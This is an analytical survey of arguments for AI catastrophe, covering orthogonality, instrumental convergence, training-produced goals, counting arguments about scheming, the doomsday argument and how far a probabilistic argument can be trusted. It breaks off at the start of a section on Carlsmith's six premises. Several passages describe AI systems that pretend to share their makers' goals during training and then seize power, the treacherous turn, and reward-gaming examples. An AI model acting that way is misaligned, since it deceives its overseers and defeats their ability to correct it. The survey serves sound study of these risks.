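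In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. But its only standard for judging another goal is its present one. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will decide whether to care about ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice would produce, and it will usually keep its present goal.

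There are exceptions, in which a machine has reason to change its own goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. It also promises to maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips in return. The paperclip maker accepts because changing its goal will lead to more paperclips than refusing would.

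On the Go player, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from coming to believe it. A more intelligent system can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is *less* likely to believe it. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad if the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the machine can see that killing everyone is bad and still not care. Häggström leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that would change this, a possibility Bostrom had allowed for in 2012. Even if such truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand them.

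Häggström defends the claim that reflection leaves final goals unchanged, but largely by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more and change its mind. Häggström answered that this would show it had never been a paperclip maximiser, and that its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer doesn't tell us whether the machines people build will have fixed goals or goals that allow such a change.

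Müller and Cannon have the harder task, though, because they need a reason to think reflection leads to morality. Bales and colleagues observe that humans have general intelligence, and that some have threatened large parts of humanity without ever reconsidering. Müller and Cannon's objection shows that a system may not keep its first goal, but not that the argument is invalid. We can't predict from orthogonality where reflection would lead the system.

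### Do most goals favour survival and resources?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined an AI with randomly selected desires and asked whether rationality alone would make some kinds of choice more likely than others. He found three biases:

- It favours choices that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average of the values of its possible results, and averages are seldom extreme, so when there are several options a certain result is more often the best one. (It is also more often the worst.)
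- It favours keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted, because its later choices will then serve them.
- It favours choices that leave it with more choices later.

He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival, self-improvement and gaining resources. He concluded that these results support Bostrom's fear weakly at best.

A small calculation shows how the bias towards later choices arises. Suppose the AI can accept outcome A now, or wait and then choose between B and C. If its desires are random, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so it prefers to wait two times out of three. With ten later options, it prefers to wait ten times out of eleven. A machine that is off makes no choices, so Bostrom's defenders might use this result to argue again that the AI would tend to seek survival. But the result depends on the AI valuing each option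 separately. If it cares about only one thing, and the ten options are all alike in that respect, they count as one option and the bias disappears.

Bales and colleagues notice that Gallow's negative results depend on sampling desires at random from all possible desires. Nobody will build an AI that way. Human intentions, training data and technical limits will constrain its goals, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has argued. This weakens Bostrom's own case as much as Gallow's case against him. If a company trains a system to prove theorems, it hardly matters what most possible goals would favour. We can ask directly whether money would help the system prove theorems. It would, because the system could hire assistants and rent computers.

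Each item on the list also needs to be examined separately. The legal scholar Peter Salib, for example, argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, the same problem its makers faced with it.

### How close is close enough?

Even if training tends to produce systems with goals, and those goals tend to be slightly wrong, disaster may not follow. Katja Grace asks in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) how strongly a system would have to pursue its goals, and how far those goals would have to differ from ours, to cause a disaster.

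The danger is clearest for a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever scores highest by one fixed measure. Grace gives the example of someone who wants everything to be red and someone else who wants everything to be a cube. They are enemies if there isn't enough energy for both projects, even though everything could be a red cube.

No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations would take too long. Grace describes a range of systems, from a thermostat, to a cleverer one that might also open and close the windows, to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Many useful systems could be much less extreme than that machine. One might tidy a house by following an enormous number of rules of the form "if you are in the hallway, move north", with no tendency to look for new and surprising ways of making the house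 tidy.

She also doubts that such systems would inevitably turn into maximisers. A system might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it responds to this inconsistency by deciding to like oranges and pears equally, its preferences still go in a circle. So a reason to become more consistent doesn't guarantee progress towards consistency, and Omohundro's argument needs evidence about how quickly real systems would change.

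Companies don't want employees who pursue the firm's success by unforeseeable means, and Grace thinks they won't want such machines either. She pictured a possible economy in which most demand was for systems that turn an input into an output in a familiar way. That picture has held up poorly, since Kraus reported in 2025 that businesses were trying to build agents that pursue goals more autonomously. Grace's more general point still holds, because an agent that books flights or writes software can be very useful while being far from the mining-empire end of the range.

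The same question of degree arises for values. People's values differ, and most of us don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as equivalent to extinction, so some amount of difference must be acceptable. The argument works only if a trained system's values differ from human values by more than that amount, and showing that there is some difference doesn't establish this.

Grace thinks $d$ may be small. An old argument for doom is that human values are fragile, so leaving out one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, might result in one perfect moment repeated forever. She replies that a face with no nose is also badly wrong, but programs that have learned to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Leaving out the dislike of boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory, just as a child drawing a face from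 memory might leave out the nose.

However, her comparison works best when the system is doing what it did in training. A face generator only has to produce another face, whereas a superintelligence would act in situations that its training examples didn't cover. Grace also accepts an important exception, which is that training might accidentally produce a system that has a quite different goal, understands its situation, and pretends to share our goals until it is free to act. The distance $d$ could then be enormous, however good the examples were.

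### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, try to supply the premise about training in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This is far stronger than Bostrom's "plausible default outcome". Under their claim, catastrophe could be avoided only by not building a superintelligence or by first learning to build one in a very different way.

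Kraus starts the argument from the fact that engineers do not write the behaviour of a modern AI system. Instead, a simple procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from reading the weights what the system will do. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to behave as though it has goals, as a chess program does when it defends its queen, but those goals may not be the ones its trainers intended.

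Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence for that last step is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat. Their descendants invented ice cream, the calorie-free sweetener sucralose and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody who knew only what evolution selected for could easily have predicted this. They expect a superintelligence to develop its own equivalents of sucralose, strange things that it prefers to whatever its trainers rewarded. They think its goals are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and that it would have no reason to keep people around.

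Some laboratory evidence suggests that training can go wrong in roughly this way. Bales and colleagues describe an AI system that learned to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. Picking up shields helped against the monsters, but when the researchers moved the system to a place with no monsters, it kept collecting shields, which wasted its time. Another system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles to collect them and never tried to win the race. Both failures were easy to notice, and neither system was trying to hide anything, so they are better evidence that AI systems can end up with the wrong goals than that those goals would be lethal.

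One objection to the analogy is that AI training selects much more finely than evolution. Evolution shaped brains indirectly, by selecting genes that influence how a brain grows and what it finds rewarding, and left the rest to experience. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, calculates how each weight contributed to an error and changes all of them slightly to reduce it. The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope adds that people generally learn to love ice cream by eating it, so ice cream is part of their brains' training and not something they met only afterwards.

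Defenders can answer that finer adjustments still respond only to behaviour. If two sets of goals would make a system act identically on every training example, the training signal does not favour the set its designers intended. This is correct, but it shows only that training does not fully determine the goals. Whether training tends to produce the intended goals or strange ones depends on which are simpler for a network to learn. Evolution is weak evidence about that because it worked on different material by a different method.

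Kraus makes the more practical objection that no engineer could pause evolution, see how it was going, test the animals and change the process. The philosopher Maarten Boudry suggests dog breeding as a better comparison, because breeders selected for friendliness and mostly got it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to proposals for inspecting AI systems that being able to see a problem doesn't mean being able to fix it. They also think that methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first one strong enough to be dangerous, which would leave only one chance to get it right. The comparison with dog breeding doesn't address that worry, because dogs are less intelligent than their breeders.

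Predictability is also disputed. In a comment on a repost of Hanson's review of the book, Falk Lieder argues that our taste for sucralose was foreseeable. An animal with limited brainpower will detect food by a few rough signs, such as sweetness, and something new that shares those signs will fool it. If engineers can foresee similar errors in AI, they can guard against them. Erich Grunewald replies that the argument holds for sweeteners but not for peacocks' tails, poetry or monasteries. Someone might expect surprises and still have no idea what they would be.

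The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, thinks that the argument proves too much. He takes the argument to be that we can't predict what a mind will want once it has changed a great deal from the conditions that shaped it, that happiness and value are rare among possible minds, and that a powerful mind with unpredictable wants will kill us. But our distant descendants will also change through selection and learning, and they may be far more powerful than anyone who has stayed the same. By this reasoning we should expect them to be joyless killers and prevent them from existing, which hardly anyone believes.

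Some defenders told Hanson that AI will change faster than people do. He answers that human culture already changes values quickly, and that calendar years matter less than how much happens in them. Others said human desires are harder to reshape than a machine's, but he thinks culture makes us very pliable too.

The second reply is better than Hanson allows. Our descendants will probably start from human brains, with human hunger, affection and fear, and the cultures they inherit will have to suit those brains. An AI need share none of this. But a defender who relies on this difference is now claiming that a mind with nothing like our biology becomes dangerously unpredictable even after learning from an enormous amount of human writing. That differs from the original claim that any mind becomes unpredictable when it changes, and it needs evidence about minds unlike ours. Hanson's objection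 therefore undercuts the general form of the argument without showing that AI is safe.

He also says that we can infer something about what a mind wants from its training, and that some of our influence can come after the start. There might be a long period in which people observe what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like. And being unable to predict what an AI will want doesn't by itself imply that it will want something terrible. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that very few of the things it might want are compatible with our survival, which is a counting argument.

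### What would defeat each step

Orthogonality is hard to refute as a claim about what is possible. Someone would have to show that high intelligence rules out most goals, and even then the remaining goals might include dangerous ones. Orthogonality is much easier to challenge as a guide to what will probably happen. For example, if a machine could not learn to understand people as well as it would need to without also coming to care about them, dangerous goals could be possible but rare.

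Developers could rebut the claim that a superintelligence could overpower humanity by showing that their safeguards hold against a system actively trying to defeat them, and that the other AI systems they rely on will not join it. Evidence that laboratories, factories and experiments limit the speed of research would weaken the version of the claim in which one machine takes over suddenly. It would do little to weaken the version in which power shifts to machines gradually. Laws about what people may delegate to machines could address that risk more directly.

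Instrumental convergence would lose its force for a system that had modest or short-term goals, or that behaved more like Grace's house-tidying machine than like a maximiser. Designers might also give a system a stronger reason to accept being switched off, so that its reason to survive would remain but be outweighed, like Ross's promise.

The premise about bad goals is the most open to challenge, because it is a claim about what engineers will produce. Evidence that training reliably produces goals close enough to ours to avoid catastrophe, even in situations unlike the training examples, would rebut it. Such evidence is hard to get from behaviour alone. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system with bad goals cooperates while it is weak, because that is the best way to become strong, and then strikes when nobody can stop it. A machine that behaves well in a test might be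 friendly or might be waiting, so inspecting how it reaches its decisions would provide better evidence than a long record of good conduct.

Even without such a discovery, the comparison with evolution would be uninformative if gradient descent turned out to work too differently. Bostrom's argument would then have the same gap it had in 2014, which Yudkowsky and Soares tried to fill.

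## Arguments from counting possible outcomes

A counting argument infers that an outcome is likely because most of the possibilities lead to it. Someone who doesn't know what goals training produces in an AI system might argue that most of the goals the system could have would be disastrous, and that we know of nothing that favours the safe ones, so the system will probably end up with a disastrous one.

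Suppose there are $n_B$ bad possibilities and $n_G$ good ones, and let $w_B$ and $w_G$ be the average probability of a single possibility of each kind. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} = \frac{n_B}{n_G} \times \frac{w_B}{w_G}$$

Counting gives only the first ratio on the right. Counting arguments usually assume the second ratio is 1 and justify this by the principle of indifference, which says that we should give possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to think one likelier than another. Nine out of ten settings of the owner's lever led to disaster, but the second ratio was close to zero because she knew which setting to choose.

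The principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possible outcome, works for dice and lottery tickets. But the AI researchers Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. Its success with dice is therefore no evidence that it works for things nobody designed to be fair.

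### Bertrand's chord

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that the principle can contradict itself. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Here are three ways to choose it:

- **Pick two points on the circle.** Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
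- **Pick a radius, then a point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius.** Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- **Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as a midpoint.** The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within half a radius of the centre. That region has a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

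One method treats all endpoints as equally likely, another all distances along a radius, and the third all midpoints. The principle of indifference doesn't determine which to use. We can calculate the answer once we know how somebody draws the chord. If she spins a pointer twice to pick two points on the rim, the answer is 1/3.

Belrose and Pope note that a cruder division of the possibilities, into "it happens" and "it doesn't", makes any event 50 per cent likely.

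### Carlsmith's counting argument

The best-developed counting argument about AI concerns systems that only pretend to share their makers' goals. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) examined scheming, in which a system performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed system that understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and has been trained by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

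Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. Its goal could be gold coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer's long-term goal could be nearly anything, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because each could give it a reason to collect coins now and seize power later. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

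A cruder argument than Carlsmith's is that an AI system will probably have bad goals because most possible goals are bad. He compares this to claiming that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, which ignores the fact that engineers don't arrange the parts at random. His own argument allows for selection by counting only the systems that do well in training. It assumes that scheming would work, though he has doubts about that. For example, training might keep changing a system's goals even while it was scheming.

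Even so, he doesn't accept the argument in this strict form, because it treats every high-scoring system as equally likely. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If each restaurant is equally likely, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 91 per cent. If each cuisine is equally likely, it is 33 per cent. As with Bertrand's chord, the answer depends on which possibilities we treat as equally likely, and to guess well we need to know what Bob likes to eat.

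Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser version, which he calls the "hazy" counting argument. He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think training will avoid them all. He would give little weight to the possibility that a system feigns good behaviour to get its developers a pay rise, because only one odd goal would lead to that. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled. It avoids Bertrand's problem only because it no longer derives a number from the count. His 25 per cent estimate is a judgement about all the considerations in his report, and nobody could calculate it from the number of possible schemers.

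He also shows how quickly selection could overcome a lopsided count. If there were $2^{100}$ goals that lead to scheming for every one that doesn't, and each step of training could rule out half the remaining goals, a hundred steps could make up the difference. A large training run may have more than a million steps.

But these steps help only if they remove schemers faster than non-schemers. A step that removed half of each would leave the ratio at $2^{100}$ to one. Rewarding good behaviour may not separate the two groups, because schemers behave well in training too. But a schemer also has to work out that behaving well serves its real goal, and watch for chances to stop. Carlsmith's main hope is that this extra reasoning makes schemers slightly worse at their tasks, so that training favours systems that don't need it.

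### The same count applied to memorising

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that training will produce networks that memorise their training examples and never generalise. A network that only memorises can do anything with new examples, whereas one that has learned the underlying pattern must get them right, so there are vastly more ways to memorise than to generalise.

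They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers to add and 19,999 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 992 of the pairs, which left

$$19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$$

ways to answer the rest. Only one of these gets every answer right, and a typical one is right about once in 20,000 problems. Networks trained on this task nevertheless learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

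Bad networks are possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that got nearly all the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. These networks often had weights very similar to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. Training evidently doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the examples.

Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments provide no evidence that AI will scheme, and they put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their parallel does show that we can't infer what a trained network will do directly from what most functions that fit the training examples do. But undercutting an argument for scheming doesn't by itself justify a figure as low as 0.1 per cent. For that they need evidence that training disfavours schemers, which they give only briefly. They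 say, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it noticed a chance to escape.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the case for doom to the creationist claim that a protein is as unlikely to assemble itself as a tornado is to assemble a Boeing 747. That claim ignores that natural selection builds on small improvements and that working proteins resemble each other. The comparison is fair to the cruder argument that Carlsmith also rejects, but less fair to Carlsmith's own argument. Natural selection favours proteins that work, while we don't know whether training favours systems that share our goals over systems that only appear to.

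In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith argued that a reasonable method can fail once without being discredited. Suppose Bob's town also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that he spent last Saturday playing golf. A bet on the cinema would have lost, but we have learned only that Bob likes golf, which is weak evidence about what he eats. Similarly, before anyone had tried neural networks, it may have been reasonable to expect them to memorise their training data, and the fact that they don't may be only weak evidence about scheming.

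Critics could answer that networks generalise because training favours some particular property, and that schemers lack it. Carlsmith asks what the property is. If it is simplicity, that may help schemers, because so many goals could lead to scheming that some will be very simple. If it is behaving the same way on new examples as on old ones, a schemer could have that property too, since it pursues one goal throughout.

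He also asks what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, most of us would give each person a probability of about one in a thousand of being the murderer, even though no random process picked the murderer. This is a good objection to rejecting the principle outright. But it isn't clear that an AI's possible goals divide naturally into units we can count, as a town divides into people.

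The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests, as a compromise, applying the principle only to whatever explains the rest. If spins of a pointer determine the ends of a chord, and the ends determine its midpoint, we should treat all results of the spins as equally likely and calculate everything else from them. Belrose and Pope think even this wouldn't justify counting goals, because they regard an AI's "goal" as a summary of its habits, not their cause. Carlsmith thinks goals do cause behavior, at least in people. Someone buys a ticket to New York, for example, because he wants to go there. But even if goals explain what an AI does, training explains its goals, so under Huemer's rule we would still have to start from the training process.

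### Counting programs instead of behaviours

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope counted functions when they should have counted the ways of implementing each function. A function here is a complete list of which answer goes with which question, so many different programs can implement the same one.

Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long. A rule for adding numbers takes up 100 bits, and the other 900 can be anything because they have no effect. That makes $2^{900}$ programs that add correctly. A program that memorises its examples needs 600 bits to store them, and its remaining 400 bits determine how it answers new questions. There are only $2^{400}$ programs of this kind, so the ones that add correctly outnumber them by $2^{500}$ to one. By this count, we should expect networks to generalise, and they do.

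If Hubinger is right, the example of memorising discredits only counts of functions. He thinks a proper count still gives some support to the worry about scheming. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay explained why it might. A program that specifies helpfulness has to use some of its bits to define it. A program that takes its goal from whatever is in the leftover bits doesn't need to, so there are many more programs of that kind.

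However, a schemer also needs bits for the machinery of planning and deception. More importantly, nobody has counted how many settings of a real network's weights produce schemers. Critics replied to Hubinger that "more settings lead to scheming than to honesty" is a claim about real networks that could easily be false. He accepts that it is difficult to draw conclusions about something like deception from a network's low-level properties. His correction makes the counting argument more credible, but it also means we can't do the count without a good theory of how networks learn.

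### Are friendly goals rare however we count?

Bertrand's three answers differ, but none is as small as one in a million. If every sensible way of counting made friendly goals extremely rare, it wouldn't matter much which way we used. People debated this on an online forum in May 2026, after a post there used Bertrand's problem to criticise counting arguments about AI.

One defender of counting arguments asked readers to imagine an enormous network with random weights. He argued that a few settings of the weights would produce a superintelligence, but only a tiny fraction of those superintelligences would be friendly. He thought this would hold under almost any measure, unless someone had built very specific information into it to make friendly goals common.

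The post's author said this was a counting argument about counting arguments and had the same weakness. In the author's parallel from biology, hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Yet plenty of intelligent animals have legs, because natural selection favours legs. We don't know how hard it would be to set up a process that favours AI systems that leave us alone.

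The defender is probably right about measures that contain no information about people. But developers train AI on an enormous amount of human writing, which is the sort of specific information he had in mind. He illustrated his own view with made-up figures: a chance of one in $10^{9999}$ that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, about 20 per cent after training on human text, and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. On those figures, the original count hardly affects the answer, which depends nearly entirely on what training does.

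Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay separately discussed an experiment in which researchers trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to make the system learn to go for the coin, even though countless strange goals would have fitted those games equally well.

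Other commenters pointed out that a system like this can't scheme. A system that could scheme would have reason to collect the coin to avoid suspicion, so almost any goal would fit the training games. The experiment is therefore good evidence that simple systems tend to learn the intended goal when the examples are varied enough, but weak evidence about systems that understand they are in training.

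### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument counts places in human history instead of goals. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it, and John Leslie, who devised the firing-squad example, developed it.

The doomsday argument starts from an analogy with drawing balls from an urn. *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* describes an urn that holds either ten numbered balls or a million, with equal probability. If you draw a ball at random and it is number 7, you can be about 99.999 per cent sure that the urn holds ten, because a 7 is far less likely to be drawn from a million balls than from ten. Carter and Leslie apply the same reasoning to a person's birth rank, which is her place in the birth order of all humans who will ever live.

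Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, takes our birth rank to be about 60 billion. He compares two hypotheses: that there will be 200 billion humans in total, or 200 trillion. Say that, after considering wars, asteroids and other threats, we think the smaller total is only 1 per cent likely. Bostrom then applies what he calls the self-sampling assumption, that each observer should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class, the group she counts herself among. If the total is $N$, the chance of having any particular birth rank is $1/N$. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the smaller total, given our rank, is

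$$\frac{0.01 \times \frac{1}{2\times10^{11}}}{0.01 \times \frac{1}{2\times10^{11}} + 0.99 \times \frac{1}{2\times10^{14}}} = \frac{10}{10.99} \approx 0.91$$

We began with a 1 per cent chance that humanity would end early and arrived at 91 per cent. Bostrom starts from 5 per cent and arrives at 98 per cent.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the argument depends on a form of indifference, the assumption that each place in a possible human history is equally likely to be ours before we take our birth rank into account.

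*A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* explains that reducing threats to humanity is still worthwhile if we accept the argument, because it lowers the initial probability of doom, and therefore the probability after applying the argument. If safety measures cut the initial risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the final figure falls from 91 per cent to 50 per cent.

Bostrom uses a thought experiment to defend treating ourselves as a random sample even though we know roughly what our birth rank is. A machine creates one prisoner, in cell 1, then tosses a coin and creates 99 more, in cells 2 to 100, only if it lands heads. A prisoner who knows all this but can't see her cell number should presumably think that heads and tails are equally likely. If she then steps out and finds that she was in cell 1, she should be about 99 per cent sure of tails, because only one prisoner in a hundred would find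 this after heads. The doomsday argument uses our birth rank as evidence in the same way.

But the self-sampling assumption also has bizarre consequences. Suppose Adam and Eve are the only humans and know that, if Eve has a child, they will have billions of descendants. Being the first two of billions of people would be an astonishing coincidence, so Eve should conclude that her chance of becoming pregnant is less than one in a billion. By the same reasoning, if the couple firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer passes their cave, Adam should expect a deer to pass. Bostrom argues that Adam wouldn't have power over deer, but he accepts that, on the assumption, it would be rational for Adam to expect one.

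### Cancelling the shift

The best-known reply to the doomsday argument adds a step before it. According to the self-indication assumption, the fact that you exist is evidence that there are many observers, and you should favour each hypothesis in proportion to how many it contains. The total of 200 trillion then gets a thousandfold boost over the total of 200 billion. When you learn your birth rank, the smaller total gets a thousandfold boost in return, so you are back where you started:

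$$P(N \mid \text{you exist with this rank}) \propto P(N) \times N \times \frac{1}{N} = P(N)$$

With the figures above, the chance that humanity ends early falls from 1 per cent to about 1 in 99,000 and then returns to 1 per cent.

But the self-indication assumption also supports conclusions that seem too easy to reach. A philosopher could use it to declare, without any experiments, that a theory with a trillion times as many observers as its rival is almost certainly true. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that the assumption favours a universe crowded with civilisations, although nobody has detected any others. Defenders of the assumption would have to suppose that something suppresses observers. The apparent conflict isn't decisive, since astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky.

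One difficulty with the self-sampling assumption is deciding who belongs in the reference class. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that a person could do one calculation for *Homo sapiens* and another for the whole genus *Homo*. It also treats birth rank as only slightly informative about the total number of humans. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* adds that our descendants might differ so much from us that they fall outside our class. The smaller total could then be correct without anyone dying in a catastrophe.

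*Against Self-Location* (2024) goes further and questions whether reason requires us to accept any such principle. It accepts that a driver can treat herself as a randomly chosen driver on a motorway when she works out how fast the lanes will move. But if assumptions about our place in the universe are based only on what feels right, we should be wary of drawing strong conclusions from them.

### What a count can supply

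Indifference is better justified for motorway drivers than for birth ranks because we can find out how drivers end up in their lanes. Nothing picked us from a list of all the humans who will ever live, so we have no selection process to investigate. Bostrom accepts this and presents the self-sampling assumption as a rule for reasoning. We can therefore assess the doomsday argument only by deciding how we ought to reason. Learning more about wars or asteroids changes only the prior probability of extinction that we put into the argument.

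A counting argument about AI is easier to test, because training is a real process. If only one goal in $2^{100}$ were safe, a developer would have to explain what would lead training to one of the safe goals. It wouldn't be enough to say she knew of no reason to expect a bad result. A count can justify asking for this explanation even when we can't turn the count into a probability.

If the developer has good reason to expect training to produce a system that shares our goals, the count no longer matters. Someone who has watched a factory build cars learns nothing about the next car from the number of ways to scatter its parts. We already know that training doesn't pick at random from the networks that fit the examples, and this undercuts any argument that assumes it does. But we can't conclude from this that training favours systems that share our goals over systems that pretend to. It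 could favour the pretenders even more strongly than the count suggests.

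## How much probability an argument can carry

Someone who finds no fault in an argument for catastrophe should still allow for faults she has missed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much difference this makes for the opposite kind of argument, in which scientists conclude that a disaster is almost impossible.

They imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The scientists who wrote it have really estimated the chance of a catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. Soundness here requires a theory and a model that are accurate enough for the purpose, and calculations without mistakes. Let $X$ be the catastrophe, and let $A$ mean that the argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, it happens either with $A$ true or with $A$ false, so

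$$P(X) = P(X \wedge A) + P(X \wedge \neg A)$$

Rewriting each term with a conditional probability gives

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

The calculation for the boulder and the lever had the same form, with intervention in place of soundness.

Suppose the argument looks very solid, so that the chance of a flaw is only one in a thousand. Suppose also that a catastrophe would be unlikely even if there were a flaw, again one in a thousand. Then

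$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Ord and colleagues suspect that more than one argument in a thousand is flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them checked papers as closely as the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A model can also be wrong even when the underlying theory is good, as in the miscalculation of the Castle Bravo test's yield.

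Doubt about the argument raises the estimate in this example only because the estimate starts so close to zero. Ord and colleagues point out that the effect is symmetric, so the same doubt lowers an estimate that starts close to one.

### A ceiling on doom

Take an argument that makes catastrophe 99 per cent likely if it is sound. (For an overall forecast, the 99 per cent has to allow for the chance of prevention.) A reader is 80 per cent sure that the argument is sound, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if it weren't. Her credence in catastrophe should be

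$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.812$$

If she were only 50 per cent sure that the argument was sound, it should be about 55 per cent.

Strengthening the conclusion would hardly change this. Even if a sound argument made catastrophe certain, the first reader could get no higher than 82 per cent, because

$$P(X) \le 1 - P(\neg A)\,P(\neg X \mid \neg A)$$

Her doubts about the argument limit how sure she can be of catastrophe. To be more than 90 per cent sure of it, she would have to be about 90 per cent sure that the argument was sound, which is hard to justify when several of its steps are disputed. If it has four steps, and she is 95 per cent sure of each one given the earlier ones, she is only 81 per cent sure of all four.

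The hardest number to estimate is $P(X \mid \neg A)$, because an argument can fail in many ways. If it fails because no one can build a superintelligence, then a superintelligence won't kill us. If it fails because it is wrong about how training shapes goals, the goals might still turn out badly for some other reason. The 10 per cent is an average over cases like these, weighted by how likely each one is.

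An unsound argument for catastrophe is therefore not evidence of safety. If a critic finds a fatal flaw in the argument, the reader's credence in catastrophe drops from 81 per cent to 10. To go lower, the reader would need a reason to expect that catastrophe will be avoided. Another reader, who has separate grounds for putting the risk at 40 per cent, should go back to 40 per cent.

### When a second argument helps

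Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. Suppose there are two arguments for catastrophe, each with a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and either would make catastrophe 99 per cent likely. If both fail, the chance is 10 per cent. Independent arguments both fail a quarter of the time, so

$$P(X) = 0.75 \times 0.99 + 0.25 \times 0.1 \approx 0.77$$

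The second argument raises the total from 55 to 77 per cent, and a third argument of the same quality would raise it to 88 per cent.

Arguments for the same conclusion are seldom independent, though. In one story a single machine outwits everyone, and in another people gradually hand over control to many machines, but both usually assume that training will produce harmful goals. Suppose that this shared premise has a 60 per cent chance of being true and that, if it is, the rest of each argument holds independently five times in six. Each argument still has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. But now the chance that at least one is sound is only

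$$0.6 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2\right) \approx 0.58$$

and the probability of catastrophe comes to 62 per cent instead of 77. Adding more stories that rely on the same premise could never take it above about 63 per cent. A reader who meets a long list of routes to disaster should check how many of them would survive if a single assumption turned out to be false.

### Six conditions for catastrophe

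Instead of judging an argument as a whole, a forecaster can divide it into steps and estimate each one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for catastrophe by 2070. He gave a probability for each of six premises, on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

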